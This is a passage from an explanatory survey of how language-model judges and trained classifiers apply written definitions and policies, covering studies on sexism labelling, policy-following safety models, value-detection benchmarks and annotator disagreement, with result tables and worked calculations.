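
This works only if the verdict depends on the supplied text. A judge that received a new policy but kept applying the old one might lose little accuracy. *Case as Judge* describes a collection of 50,000 posts in which a policy change altered 10,000 labels. A judge that applied the old policy perfectly would still label 80% of the posts correctly under the new one.

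### Judging sexism by a stated value

Bang and colleagues started from a collection of sexist remarks that people had sorted into 19 categories, such as role stereotyping, victim blaming and the pay gap. They wrote two opposing statements for each category, 38 in total. The remarks in a category count as sexist under one statement and acceptable under the other.

No existing dataset paired such statements with verdicts, so the researchers generated one with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They gave it a statement, the label they wanted and five sample remarks, and it wrote more remarks of the same kind. They kept up to 200 per category and paired each with both statements for that category. They also attached unrelated statements to teach the label "not applicable". An invented remark, "Women here earn less because they do less", would appear in the training data like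 this:

| Statement supplied with the remark | Label |
|---|---|
| Equal work deserves equal pay | Sexist |
| Women's lower pay reflects a smaller contribution | Not sexist |
| Victims are never to blame for harassment | Not applicable |

Bang and colleagues used 10,722 such examples to train and tune three small models, the largest with 125 million parameters. The test set had 17,720 pairs of a statement and a human-written remark, divided equally among the three correct labels.

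| Classifier | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| OPT-175B with a few examples in the prompt | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| BART, trained on the few human-labelled examples | 63.2% | 54.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the few human-labelled examples | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained with generated examples | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| BART, trained with generated examples | 74.1% | 74.4% |
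| *Added calculation: a rule that ignores the remark* | *66.7%* | *53.3%* |

Weighted F1 is the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is. By this measure, the small models did much better than the large model that had written most of their training data. Bang and colleagues suggest that writing a remark on request is easier for a language model than choosing the right label.

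People checked the generated examples in two categories and found that 69% of the pay-gap remarks were both relevant and sexist, compared with only 25% of the remarks meant to show internalised sexism (sexism from women themselves). BART scored above 90% on the pay gap but did poorly on internalised sexism. One of the statements for that category says that women cannot be sexist, so the right label depends on who wrote the remark, which may not be clear from the text.

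The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, shows what a classifier would score if it ignored the remark and always answered "sexist" for a statement that condemns and "not sexist" for one that permits. It would get two thirds of the test right and miss every "not applicable" case. If the unrelated statements are split equally between condemning and permitting, "sexist" and "not sexist" each have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. The F1 for "not applicable" is 0, so the average F1 is 0.533.

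The two models trained only on human-labelled examples score almost the same as this rule. Their accuracy is also well above their F1, which would happen if they rarely predicted "not applicable". They may have learned little more than how to tell statements that condemn something from statements that permit it.

The rule does so well because annotators had already judged every remark in the test to be sexist. If a statement is relevant to the remark, the label depends only on which side the statement takes. The test never pairs the statement about equal pay with a harmless remark about salaries, for which the right answer would be "not sexist". A classifier could therefore get a perfect score by matching topics and recognising the statement's side, without working out whether a text complies with a value. BART must have used the remarks to score 74.4%, but perhaps only for their topic.

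Bang and colleagues also left three categories out of training and tested the models on the corresponding statements. Weighted F1 fell to 55.9% for BART and 56.6% for RoBERTa, with an accuracy of 58% for both. If the labels were equally common in this test too, the rule that ignores the remark would have been more accurate. It may be easy to guess whether even an unfamiliar statement is condemning or permitting, since seven of the 19 condemning statements contain the words "not acceptable" and none of the permitting ones do. The experiment showed that a small classifier can change its verdict when the stated value changes, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier can apply a value it has not seen before.

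### Whole policies in the prompt

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone can download. A developer supplies a written policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements under written policies. Such a model still learns from labelled examples, but the examples teach it to apply policies in general, so a developer can supply a policy that was not in the training data.

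OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports results from a test in which the model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
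| gpt-oss-120b, on which the larger version is based | 32.5% |

Training on policies raised the larger model's score by 14 points and put it slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model. The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. If a judge were right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. On ToxicChat, a public test for which OpenAI wrote one short policy, gpt-5-thinking had an F1 of 81.0% and the larger safeguard model had 79.3%.

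Classifiers trained only on labels can still be more accurate, and they need much less computing power to run. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the computing power in some of OpenAI's product launches.

The written reasoning lets a developer look for the step where a verdict went wrong. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the supplied policy, so a developer still has to check even a sensible explanation against the policy's wording.

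Other developers have since built smaller models for the same purpose. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model that reads a content policy and decides whether a text violates it. Majumdar and colleagues included a newer model, Shieldstral-1.0-3B, in their tests on Bluesky posts. They gave it the full policy and asked ten questions about each post, one for each kind of harm. By contrast, Llama Guard 4 applies its own list of harms by default, so the researchers had to override its usual input to insert Bluesky's policy.

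### Exceptions and unfamiliar terms

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-safeguard and ten general-purpose models on policies written for particular applications. The test has 1,000 conversations between a user and an AI system, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

The easiest policies have about 16 rules that apply independently. The next level adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The hardest policies have a similar structure but use invented concepts, so a judge cannot rely on prior knowledge of safety. The table shows how often each judge listed exactly the right rules.

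| Judge | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard scored 2.0% at finding the exact set of broken rules when it had to work through a whole policy with exceptions. Its score rose to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time and the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. The model could apply many of the rules but could not work out which of them affected each other. Neither method helped much with invented concepts.

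Any errors in the labels limit how high these scores can go. Language models wrote the policies and decided by majority vote which rules each conversation broke. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the decisions, and the researchers removed the cases the experts disputed. If 2% of the remaining labels were wrong, at random, a perfect judge would match every label for a conversation only 72% of the time with 16 rules and 51% of the time with 33. The drop for gpt-oss-safeguard is far too large for label errors to explain.

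Value definitions also contain exceptions. A judge that misses the exception for safety rules in the repaired definition of Conformity will mislabel the sentence about laboratory goggles. Zhang, He and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, in which a judge applied an exception because one phrase matched, despite context that ruled it out.

With independent rules, a common error was matching a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was negated. For example, a classifier judging Conformity might count "My uncle thinks everyone should obey the dress code, but he's wrong" as support for the value. More reasoning helped little with such simple rules, and it helped GPT-5.5 most with the invented concepts.

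### Turning a definition into a checklist

A judge that receives only a definition has to interpret it again for every text. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that settles the interpretation beforehand. It studies AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and its judge reads a record of those steps. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks and covers 332 values from 28 value systems, including Schwartz's.

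Each task brings two values into conflict without naming either. Language models prepare it in three stages:

1. A model receives the definitions of both values and drafts a task, along with two lists of checkpoints. Each list describes how an agent guided by one of the values would probably act.
2. The model fills in the details of the task and makes the checkpoints concrete enough to observe.
3. A model turns the checkpoints into a checklist for each value. Every item has a question, a weight from 1 to 5, and a description of the behaviour that earns 2, 1 or 0 points.

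The prompts for the first two stages instruct the model to use the supplied definition rather than prior knowledge or stereotypes about the value's name, to reduce the risk that it will substitute its own idea of the value. Each checkpoint must also be traceable to a particular phrase in the definition.

Suppose an agent has to restart a company's booking system before noon, and one of the values is Security. An invented checklist might look like this:

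| Question | Weight | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check the backup? | 5 | Before the restart | After the restart | Never | 2 |
| Did it test the system afterwards? | 3 | Every function | Some functions | None | 1 |
| Did it restart in stages? | 2 | All services | Some services | No services | 0 |

The score for each value is:

score = 10 × Σ(weight × points) / (2 × Σ weight)

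In this example the score is 10 × (10 + 3 + 0) / 20 = 6.5 out of 10. The judge scores the competing value with a separate checklist, so an agent can do well or badly on both.

The checklist is frozen before the judge sees any agent's record, so every agent that attempts the task faces the same test, and people can correct the interpretation before anyone uses it. Psychologists reviewed all 4,335 sets of checklists, repaired 327 and rewrote 46.

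The final judge's prompt contains the agent's record, the checklists, which include the names of the values, and an instruction to use no standard other than the checklists. It does not contain the definitions, so editing the definition of Security would have no effect on the judgments until someone wrote new checklists. Fixing the interpretation in this way removes some of the flexibility that a written definition is meant to provide.

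Three psychologists also scored 100 records with the same checklists. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the judge's, and their points matched the judge's on 91.8% of individual items. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave 2 points and the psychologists gave 1. These results show that the judge applied the checklists much as the psychologists did, but not that another team would have derived the same checklists from the definitions.

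A separate test gives some evidence on that question. Six psychologists read two unlabelled model solutions for each of 120 tasks and decided which value each solution represented. The majority was right for 95% of the solutions. But the researchers had designed the solutions as clear examples of opposite values, which makes them easier to tell apart than most real behaviour.

The method suits a benchmark because many agents attempt each task. A collection of news articles contains each sentence only once, so a separate checklist for every sentence would take more work and would no longer hold every text to the same standard.

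### Vague words and changes in presentation

Dong and colleagues take their definition of Authority from Moral Foundations Theory. It mentions leadership, deference to prestigious figures and respect for traditions, but does not make clear whether following an office procedure counts. In their instructions for making an agent prioritise Authority, the researchers added documented workflows and the rules of a person's role. That is a reasonable reading, but a judge given only the original definition might not apply it.

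More detailed definitions can reduce this problem. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on news reports about political events. The models used a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for human coders, to choose one of 15 labels for what one party did to another. The distinctions can be subtle. For example, when an activist announces a hunger strike, the label is "threaten", but carrying it out is "protest" and ending it after negotiations is "yield".

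| Guidance in the prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Names of the labels only | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |

The added rules draw distinctions like those in an operational definition. Under one, peacekeepers sent to help count as aid, not as military mobilisation. The longer guidance improved the results of all four models, though the study does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the examples. An older system that used hand-written statements and a decision tree reached 0.824, so the models were still far from making full use of the codebook.

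The researchers then reversed the order of the entries in the codebook. No name or definition changed, so the labels should have stayed the same. With the longest guidance, 21.2% of the labels changed, about 66 of the 312 test cases. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.619 to 0.625, because there were almost as many new errors as new correct answers. With short definitions, 25.5% of the labels changed.

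A researcher who listed Conformity before Security might therefore get different labels for many texts than a colleague who listed Security first, even if both reported the same accuracy. The four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the order. Researchers can easily check this by running a judge with the definitions in several orders, which also identifies the texts whose labels change.

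### The model's own idea of the value

A language model's training data already contains many uses of words like "security" and "toxic", so a judge that is given a definition may return the right label because of the definition or because of the name alone. Researchers test which by attaching definitions to the wrong names. If the definition of Conformity appears under the name Security, a judge that follows the definitions should label advice to obey the office dress code "Security".

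Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran this test on three collections of political texts. They rearranged the definitions in ten ways, so that no label name kept its own definition, and gave them to Mistral-7B, a small language model.

| Collection | Followed the supplied definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave no valid label |
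|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

In all three collections, the model kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition. Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times as large, did the same in a smaller test with one rearrangement, following the new definition for 24.5% of the protest reports and none of the manifesto sentences.

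Mishra and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B and another small model on human labels that used the original names. This improved their ordinary test scores, but it also made them keep the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often under the rearranged definitions. Definition-following rose reliably in only one of six comparisons, by 2 points. Training had mainly made the models better at reproducing the old labels, though a developer who saw accuracy rise could easily conclude that they had become better at applying the definition.

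*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that models performed significantly worse when the researchers swapped or corrupted the definitions, and concludes that models rely heavily on them. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite appearing to contradict it. The drop in performance shows that the definitions affect the answers, but the new answers may still not follow the new definitions. In the collection on Pakistan, nearly two thirds of the answers matched neither the supplied definition nor the original label.

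The name seems to be part of the difficulty. He and colleagues also swapped names and definitions, and their models scored between 0.06 and 0.19 in weighted F1. Some of the original names remained elsewhere in those prompts, so contradictory instructions may explain part of the failure. But when they replaced the names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", the same models scored 0.57 with short definitions and 0.15 with examples but no definitions. The models could use a definition reasonably well when no familiar name conflicted with it. Someone who needs an unusual meaning of "security" might therefore do better to give the value a neutral name.

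Swapping the definitions of two values, such as Security and Conformity, is an extreme test, because real revisions usually keep the core of a value and move its boundary. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied a more realistic conflict in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using datasets that all concern toxic language but define it differently. For example, one about video games counts any disruptive behaviour as toxic, while definitions of hate speech require an attack on a person's identity.

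They first asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes a text toxic, then measured how similar each explanation was to a dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets, so the measure can help in choosing a model but is far from a reliable predictor of accuracy. Whether a model had memorised the texts did not predict its accuracy.

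Casanova and colleagues then looked at the errors that models made when given only the task's name. Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected 34.8% of them. Errors made with high confidence were especially hard to correct. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the datasets' labels, which no prompt could be expected to fix.

When the researchers gave the models a definition from the wrong dataset, the models' classifications changed, but their reported confidence did not fall. A developer therefore cannot find a mismatch between definition and task by looking for low-confidence classifications.

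Asking the model to write out its reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *LPG* (2026) reports that models that reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on the ideas of safety they learned in training. It instead has the model work in fixed stages, first analysing the intent of the content, then picking out the relevant parts of the policy, and finally giving a verdict.

A more direct check is to keep the content fixed and change the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with images that need different verdicts under different policies. Existing models often recognised that an image was risky but did not reliably follow the changed policy. A similar test for Security could pair the minister's sentence about immigration and living standards first with a definition that includes the economy, then with one that leaves it out. A judge that returns Security both times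 is not applying the narrower definition.

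## Combining definitions with examples

A labelled example can settle a case that a written definition leaves unclear. For instance, if the definition of Security includes the economy, a report of nearly unchanged house prices might or might not express that value. ValuesML's annotators labelled one such sentence as expressing no value.

Developers can combine definitions with examples in several ways. They can add definitions to the text that a trained classifier reads, or place examples beside the definitions in a prompt. They can also have a large model apply a definition to thousands of texts, then train a small model on the results. They can also derive a written rule from labelled texts.

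### Definitions in a trained classifier's input

Some entrants to a 2023 competition on the values behind arguments already gave their classifiers definitions. The title of a paper by Hitachi's team mentions "the importance of description texts on human values". But Yeste and Rosso point out that published systems differed in several ways at once, which made it hard to tell how much the definitions contributed.

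A May 2026 study changed one thing at a time. For each input, a search program without access to the labels picked the two closest in meaning of the study's 58 short entries about Schwartz's values. The model then read these two entries along with the input.

The input was the target sentence alone, the target sentence with up to two sentences on either side, or the full document. For the encoders, "full" meant as much of the surrounding text as fitted into 824 tokens (words or parts of words).

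Yeste and Rosso trained two sizes of the DeBERTa encoder three times each. They also prompted three language models (12, 72 and 123 billion parameters) without labelled examples. The table gives macro-F1 for the nineteen values, first without and then with the two entries.

| Model | Sentence | Nearby sentences | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, smaller | 0.260 → 0.273 | 0.280 → 0.301 | 0.285 → 0.314 |
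| DeBERTa, larger | 0.242 → 0.258 | 0.207 → 0.231 | 0.280 → 0.294 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.198 → 0.219 | 0.194 → 0.217 | 0.181 → 0.202 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.215 → 0.241 | 0.193 → 0.218 | 0.171 → 0.194 |
| Mistral, 123 billion | 0.208 → 0.236 | 0.216 → 0.241 | 0.202 → 0.220 |

The entries raised the score in all fifteen comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.030. The gain was least certain for the larger encoder with the full document, where it was statistically significant in only one of three training runs.

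Adding context improved scores less reliably. Without the entries, adding the full document raised the encoders' scores by 0.025 and 0.038 but lowered the scores of all three language models. The larger encoder, however, did worse with a few nearby sentences than with the target sentence alone.

The best encoder scored 0.314 and the best prompted model scored 0.241, although the prompted model was hundreds of times larger. The encoder was trained on labelled sentences from the same collection, while the prompted models were given none. The comparison therefore shows how useful these labels were for this collection, but it does not show that small encoders are generally better at recognising values.

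Yeste and Rosso also tried more elaborate ways of giving the entries to an encoder. One method processed the entries and the document separately and combined the results just before classification. Another let the model connect parts of the document with parts of the entries. With the smaller encoder, these methods scored 0.294 and 0.301, so placing the entries in the same text as the document worked best.

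### Relevant definitions or any definitions

The higher scores do not show whether a model applied the particular definitions it received. To test this, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two retrieved entries with two drawn at random from the same 58. They retrained the smaller encoder with random entries, so that it had the same chance to learn from them, and changed only the prompt for Gemma.

| Model and context | Gain from random entries | Further gain from relevant entries |
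|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, full document | +0.027 | +0.003 |
| Gemma, sentence | +0.008 | +0.013 |
| Gemma, nearby sentences | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| Gemma, full document | +0.001 | +0.020 |

Randomly chosen entries gave the encoder nearly all of the benefit. With two entries for every training sentence, each of the 58 entries appeared about 1,500 times per pass through the data. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the encoder learned what the labels mean from this repeated exposure, largely regardless of which entries accompanied a sentence.

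Gemma received no training, so it could not learn from repetition. Its prompt already contained one-line definitions of all nineteen values, so a random entry could add little. It benefited mainly from entries chosen for the sentence being classified.

The encoder result has two weaknesses. The study has no control with text unrelated to values, such as recipes, so some of the gain might come from training with any varied extra text. The comparison also used the full document as the search query, which gave the least accurate search results. Among sentences with at least one correct value, 32.7% received an entry about a correct value as one of their two entries, compared with 41.3% when the search used only the target sentence and 19% when the entries were random. A better search might therefore help the encoder more.

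Even so, the result matters for anyone who hopes to change a trained classifier by rewriting its definitions. If an encoder does almost as well with a random entry as with the relevant one, removing the economy from the definition of Security may barely change its output. Yeste and Rosso did not test such edits.

### When a retrieved definition causes an error

A correct definition can cause a classifier to add a wrong label, as happened with the commissioner's remark that irregular arrivals must be handled better. The smaller encoder correctly labelled the remark Conformity: rules without retrieved entries, but it also added Security: societal when given them. The retrieved entries covered Security: societal and had helped to correct the label of the minister's sentence in the same article.

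Yeste and Rosso explain that a retrieved entry makes the model more likely to return the values the entry describes. When the input is the full document, the search follows the document's general topic, so an entry about Security can affect every sentence in an article about migration. The classifier then assigns Security to sentences that are related to the topic but don't express the value.

Such errors cancel out much of the benefit. With the full document, adding entries changed the set of labels for 46.5% of the sentences. Of these, 23% became entirely correct and 20% stopped being correct. The rest were wrong before and after.

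The same tendency makes Gemma's result harder to interpret. A relevant entry usually names a value, which hints at the answer, so some of Gemma's gain may come from the name rather than from the explanation of what the value covers. Testing Gemma with only the names of the retrieved values would separate the two effects.

The gains also varied between values. For the smaller encoder with the full document, the entries raised F1 by 0.064 for Benevolence: caring and 0.047 for Security: personal, but by only 0.005 for Conformity: rules. The guidance on the border between personal and societal Security may have helped with Security: personal, but this can't be checked against the random control, whose results were not broken down by value.

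### Examples in a prompt

Yeste and Rosso did not include labelled sentences in the language models' prompts, and they call prompting with such examples the most informative condition missing from their study. If larger models made better use of the examples, the gap between them and the encoders might shrink.

*CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) compared prompts with and without examples on a different task, in which the judge had to decide whether an AI model's answer adhered to a value, opposed it or was unrelated to it. Every prompt contained the value's official definition. The table shows accuracy on texts from the main collection, edited versions of such texts, and texts from another source.

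| Values and prompt | Main collection | Edited texts | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, definition only | 53.8% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| Schwartz, definition and examples | 54.8% | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Moral foundations, definition only | 39.0% | 54.2% | 25.3% |
| Moral foundations, definition and examples | 53.1% | 53.7% | 25.5% |

For Schwartz's values, the examples hardly changed accuracy on the main collection and lowered it on texts from another source. For the moral foundations, they raised accuracy by 14 points on the main collection but made almost no difference elsewhere. This may be because the examples conveyed how one collection's annotators applied the labels, which helped little with other kinds of text.

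An example might be useful for more texts if the prompt also gave the reason for its label. If a prompt labels the sentence about laboratory goggles as Security without giving a reason, a judge could rule out Conformity for all advice about laboratories.

Examples can also contradict the definition beside them. Schwartz and colleagues deliberately left informal rules and social conventions out of Conformity: rules, but the value descriptions for the 2023 competition include them. If a developer combines Schwartz's definition with labelled arguments from that competition, the examples may treat unwritten customs as part of the value even though the definition excludes them.

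### A small model that shortlists the values

The length of a prompt with full definitions of twenty values can itself cause errors. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model tended to pick values defined near the beginning or end of such a prompt. When asked about one value at a time, the model called more than 60% of the values relevant. Asking it to reason first reduced this to 40%.

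Zhu and colleagues used labelled examples to train a smaller language model, the detector, which selects the definitions that the large model should read. They started with about 5,400 labelled arguments. For each label, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short explanation of how the argument related to the value's definition, and the detector learned to produce both the label and the explanation. They also trained it to reproduce the definitions, and they added about 8,000 generated arguments to the training data, many of them written to express rare values.

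The detector runs five times on each new argument, and its answers can vary between runs. The system accepts a value that appears in all five answers, rejects one that appears in none, and shortlists the rest. The large model then receives the argument, a worked example and the definitions of only the shortlisted values, on average 3.3 out of 20.

Suppose the detector is given the sentence "Residents must obey the curfew so that the streets stay safe". It might return Security: societal five times, Conformity: rules twice and Power: dominance once. The system would accept Security: societal immediately, and the large model would use the definitions of the other two values to determine whether they apply.

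Zhu and colleagues tested the method on arguments from the 2023 competition.

| Method | F1 | Prompt tokens per argument |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, an encoder trained on the labels | 0.42 | none |
| Best competition entry | 0.56 | none |
| GPT-4o-mini, all definitions at once | 0.53 | 2,400 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one value at a time with reasoning | 0.57 | 3,600 |
| Detector alone | 0.57 | none |
| Detector and GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 450 |
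| Detector and GPT-4o | 0.69 | 450 |

The detector and the prompted GPT-4o-mini each reached 0.57 alone, so combining them corrected errors that either would have made. These scores are for short arguments, so they are not comparable with Yeste and Rosso's, which are for sentences from news articles and manifestos.

The paper also gives three different F1 scores for the detector with GPT-4o-mini (0.66, 0.67 and 0.69). These scores vary by as much as the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in the table, so that gap is weak evidence that the more expensive model is better.

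Both lengthening and shortening the shortlist lowered F1. When the large model received the definitions of all the values that the detector had not already accepted, F1 fell to 0.59. When a value had to appear in at least two of the five answers to reach the shortlist, F1 fell to 0.62, presumably because the system discarded more correct values. The large model can't restore a value that the detector never returns, and the hard gates that Yeste and Rosso tested have the same weakness.

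The shorter prompts cut the cost of judging 3,400 arguments with GPT-4o-mini from $1.22 to $0.27. But generating the extra training texts cost $3.90, so the method saves money only after about 14,000 arguments, not counting the ten hours of training on a graphics card.

### Passing a definition on through machine labels

Large models can also supply the labels for a smaller one. Bang and colleagues had a large model write new remarks to train their classifiers. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, had GPT-4 label 20,000 existing posts from the social network VKontakte for Schwartz's ten values. They then trained encoders on these labels and used the best one to score about 1.1 million posts.

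The small model learns about the values only through GPT-4's labels. If the definition changes, GPT-4 can relabel the posts without a large team of annotators.

GPT-4 labelled each post five times, with the posts in a different order and grouping each time. To decide how to use the five answers, Milkova and Rudnev compared them with the majority view of three experts on 200 posts per value. The figures are averages over the ten values.

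| GPT-4 answers that found the value | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| At least four of five | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| All five | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The encoder's target was therefore 1 if the value was present according to at least four answers, 0.6 if according to three, and 0 otherwise. These are soft labels, because they can lie between 0 (no) and 1 (yes). Under the usual training loss, a target of 0.6 trains the encoder to return a probability of 0.6 for similar posts.

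The soft labels measure how consistent GPT-4 was, not how often it was right. A target of 1 trains the encoder to treat the value as certainly present, yet the experts' majority agreed with only about 53% of those labels. For Conformity, GPT-4's five answers had a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.09 among the experts. Five answers from one model share the same reading of the definition, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reading is correct.

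The best encoder had an F1 of 0.71 on 4,000 posts left out of training. But GPT-4 had labelled those posts too, so the score measures how well the encoder copied GPT-4. On another 1,000 posts, GPT-4's majority labels had an F1 of only 0.53 against the experts' majority labels. GPT-4's F1 was 0.75 for Benevolence, 0.48 for Security and 0.37 for Conformity.

Some of GPT-4's errors followed a pattern. It assigned values from the category Openness to Change, such as Self-direction and Stimulation, to about 10% of the posts in which the experts saw only Conservation values. For example, the experts treated a wish to be healthy as a concern for safety, while GPT-4 seemed to treat it as self-improvement. The encoder also overestimated Openness to Change. Training on more posts labelled by GPT-4 would not correct this, because the labels would contain the same error.

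Developers can instead correct the large model before training the small one. Milkova and Rudnev (2026) report in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* that repeatedly analysing a language model's errors and revising its prompt brought its labels closer to experts' labels. They also turned recurring errors into rules for deciding which labels an expert should check. For example, a rule might send every health post labelled Self-direction to an expert.

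Different language models interpreted the values differently, so a prompt corrected for one model may not suit another. Changing the model that produces the labels could change what the encoder learns even if the written definition stays the same.

### Recovering a written rule from labelled texts

The written rules for expert checks are based on mistakes. Yao and colleagues apply a similar idea to the values themselves. In their system, a large model reads labelled texts and writes "value concepts", short descriptions of behaviour that explain the labels. One concept for Self-direction is advocating personal choice in decisions that affect a person's life.

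The system works in three steps:

1. For each value, the large model reads groups of similar labelled texts and writes concepts that explain why they adhere to the value or oppose it. Each concept should cover one characteristic and apply beyond the texts it came from. The system merges concepts that have nearly the same meaning.
2. When a new text arrives, the large model writes concepts for it, and the system replaces them with the closest ones from the existing set. If nothing is close enough, it keeps the new concept.
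3. A small model, trained on the human labels, reads the text, the value's definition and the concepts. It then decides whether the text adheres to the value, opposes it or is unrelated.

The concepts are meant to make the small models less sensitive to superficial differences in wording. Yao and colleagues trained small models with the concepts on 2,463 texts for Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the same models trained without concepts.

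| Judge for Schwartz's values | Main collection | Edited texts | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, trained on labels | 64.3% | 58.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-7B with concepts | 69.9% | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on labels | 76.3% | 70.9% | 76.2% |
| Mistral-7B with concepts | 75.3% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Three crowd workers combined | 60.2% | 68.7% | 88.9% |

The concepts helped most when the new texts differed from the training texts. On the main collection, they improved Llama's accuracy by almost 6 points but slightly lowered Mistral's. Their advantage was larger with 10 or 20 labelled samples per value than with 100, so the method suits a developer with few labels. *Value Compass Benchmarks*, a 2025 platform for evaluating the values of language models, uses the method to judge open-ended answers.

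The crowd workers' low accuracy on the main collection suggests that its labels follow a standard that ordinary readers would not infer from the definitions. A model trained on the labels can reproduce that standard, so its higher accuracy does not mean it identifies Security better than people do.

The improvement also doesn't prove that the concepts describe the annotators' rule correctly. The small model still gets the whole text and the definition, so it could do well even if some concepts were wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiment with hidden norms, models often succeeded with false rules. A stricter test would give a new judge the concepts but not the labelled texts, and measure how many labels it reproduces on texts that weren't used to write the concepts.

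Even an accurate concept may not separate two values. For example, Yao and colleagues list the concept "Discouraging illegal activities and advising lawful actions", which could explain a Security label, because crime threatens safety, or a Conformity label, because the advice supports obeying the law. The system extracts concepts for each value separately, so the same concept could end up in both sets. Someone would still have to write the contrast rule for the judge, stating whether the reason for obeying the law matters.

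## Implied values and readers who disagree

A text can express a value without naming it, as in the social media post "Not all disabilities are visible!" Epstein and colleagues report that everyone who rated this post saw a strong expression of Universalism: concern and no Tradition, but the raters disagreed about Humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging other people's disabilities, while others saw much less of that value in it.

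Arguments can leave even more for the reader to fill in. One argument from the 2023 competition supports a multi-party political system because it would bring forward "many new and fresh ideas". One annotator labelled it Universalism, and another chose Achievement and Security: personal. *Will Annotators Disagree?* suggests that the first may have assumed that more parties give everyone an equal opportunity, and the second that more parties solve problems better and so keep citizens safer. Neither assumption is in the argument. More context settles some of these disagreements, but not those where readers draw different conclusions from the same words.

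### How much readers agree

Epstein and colleagues measured this disagreement on posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans. They used GPT-4o to remove posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for work, and to find posts that might express rarer values. They then asked 1,079 people in the United States to rate 30 posts each for the nineteen values, on a scale from 0 to 6. This produced ratings for 5,211 posts, with a median of six people per post.

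Participants first practised on four invented posts with clear answers. They then had to get at least two of four more posts right to continue, which is a fairly lenient requirement. To save time, they rated broad categories of values first and looked at the narrower values only in categories they had marked as expressed. A reader who skipped the category Conservation therefore gave 0 to Security, Conformity and Tradition, which may have widened some disagreements.

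The table shows how closely one person's ratings of a post matched other ratings of it, using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| Average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 600 posts | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

To fine-tune GPT-4o, the researchers took 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each, kept the 600 on which people agreed most, and trained the model to predict the average rating of each value. On new posts, its predictions matched individuals' ratings about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. People tend to agree more with an average than with one other person, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The model's higher score than a single person's therefore doesn't mean it understands the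 values better than people do.

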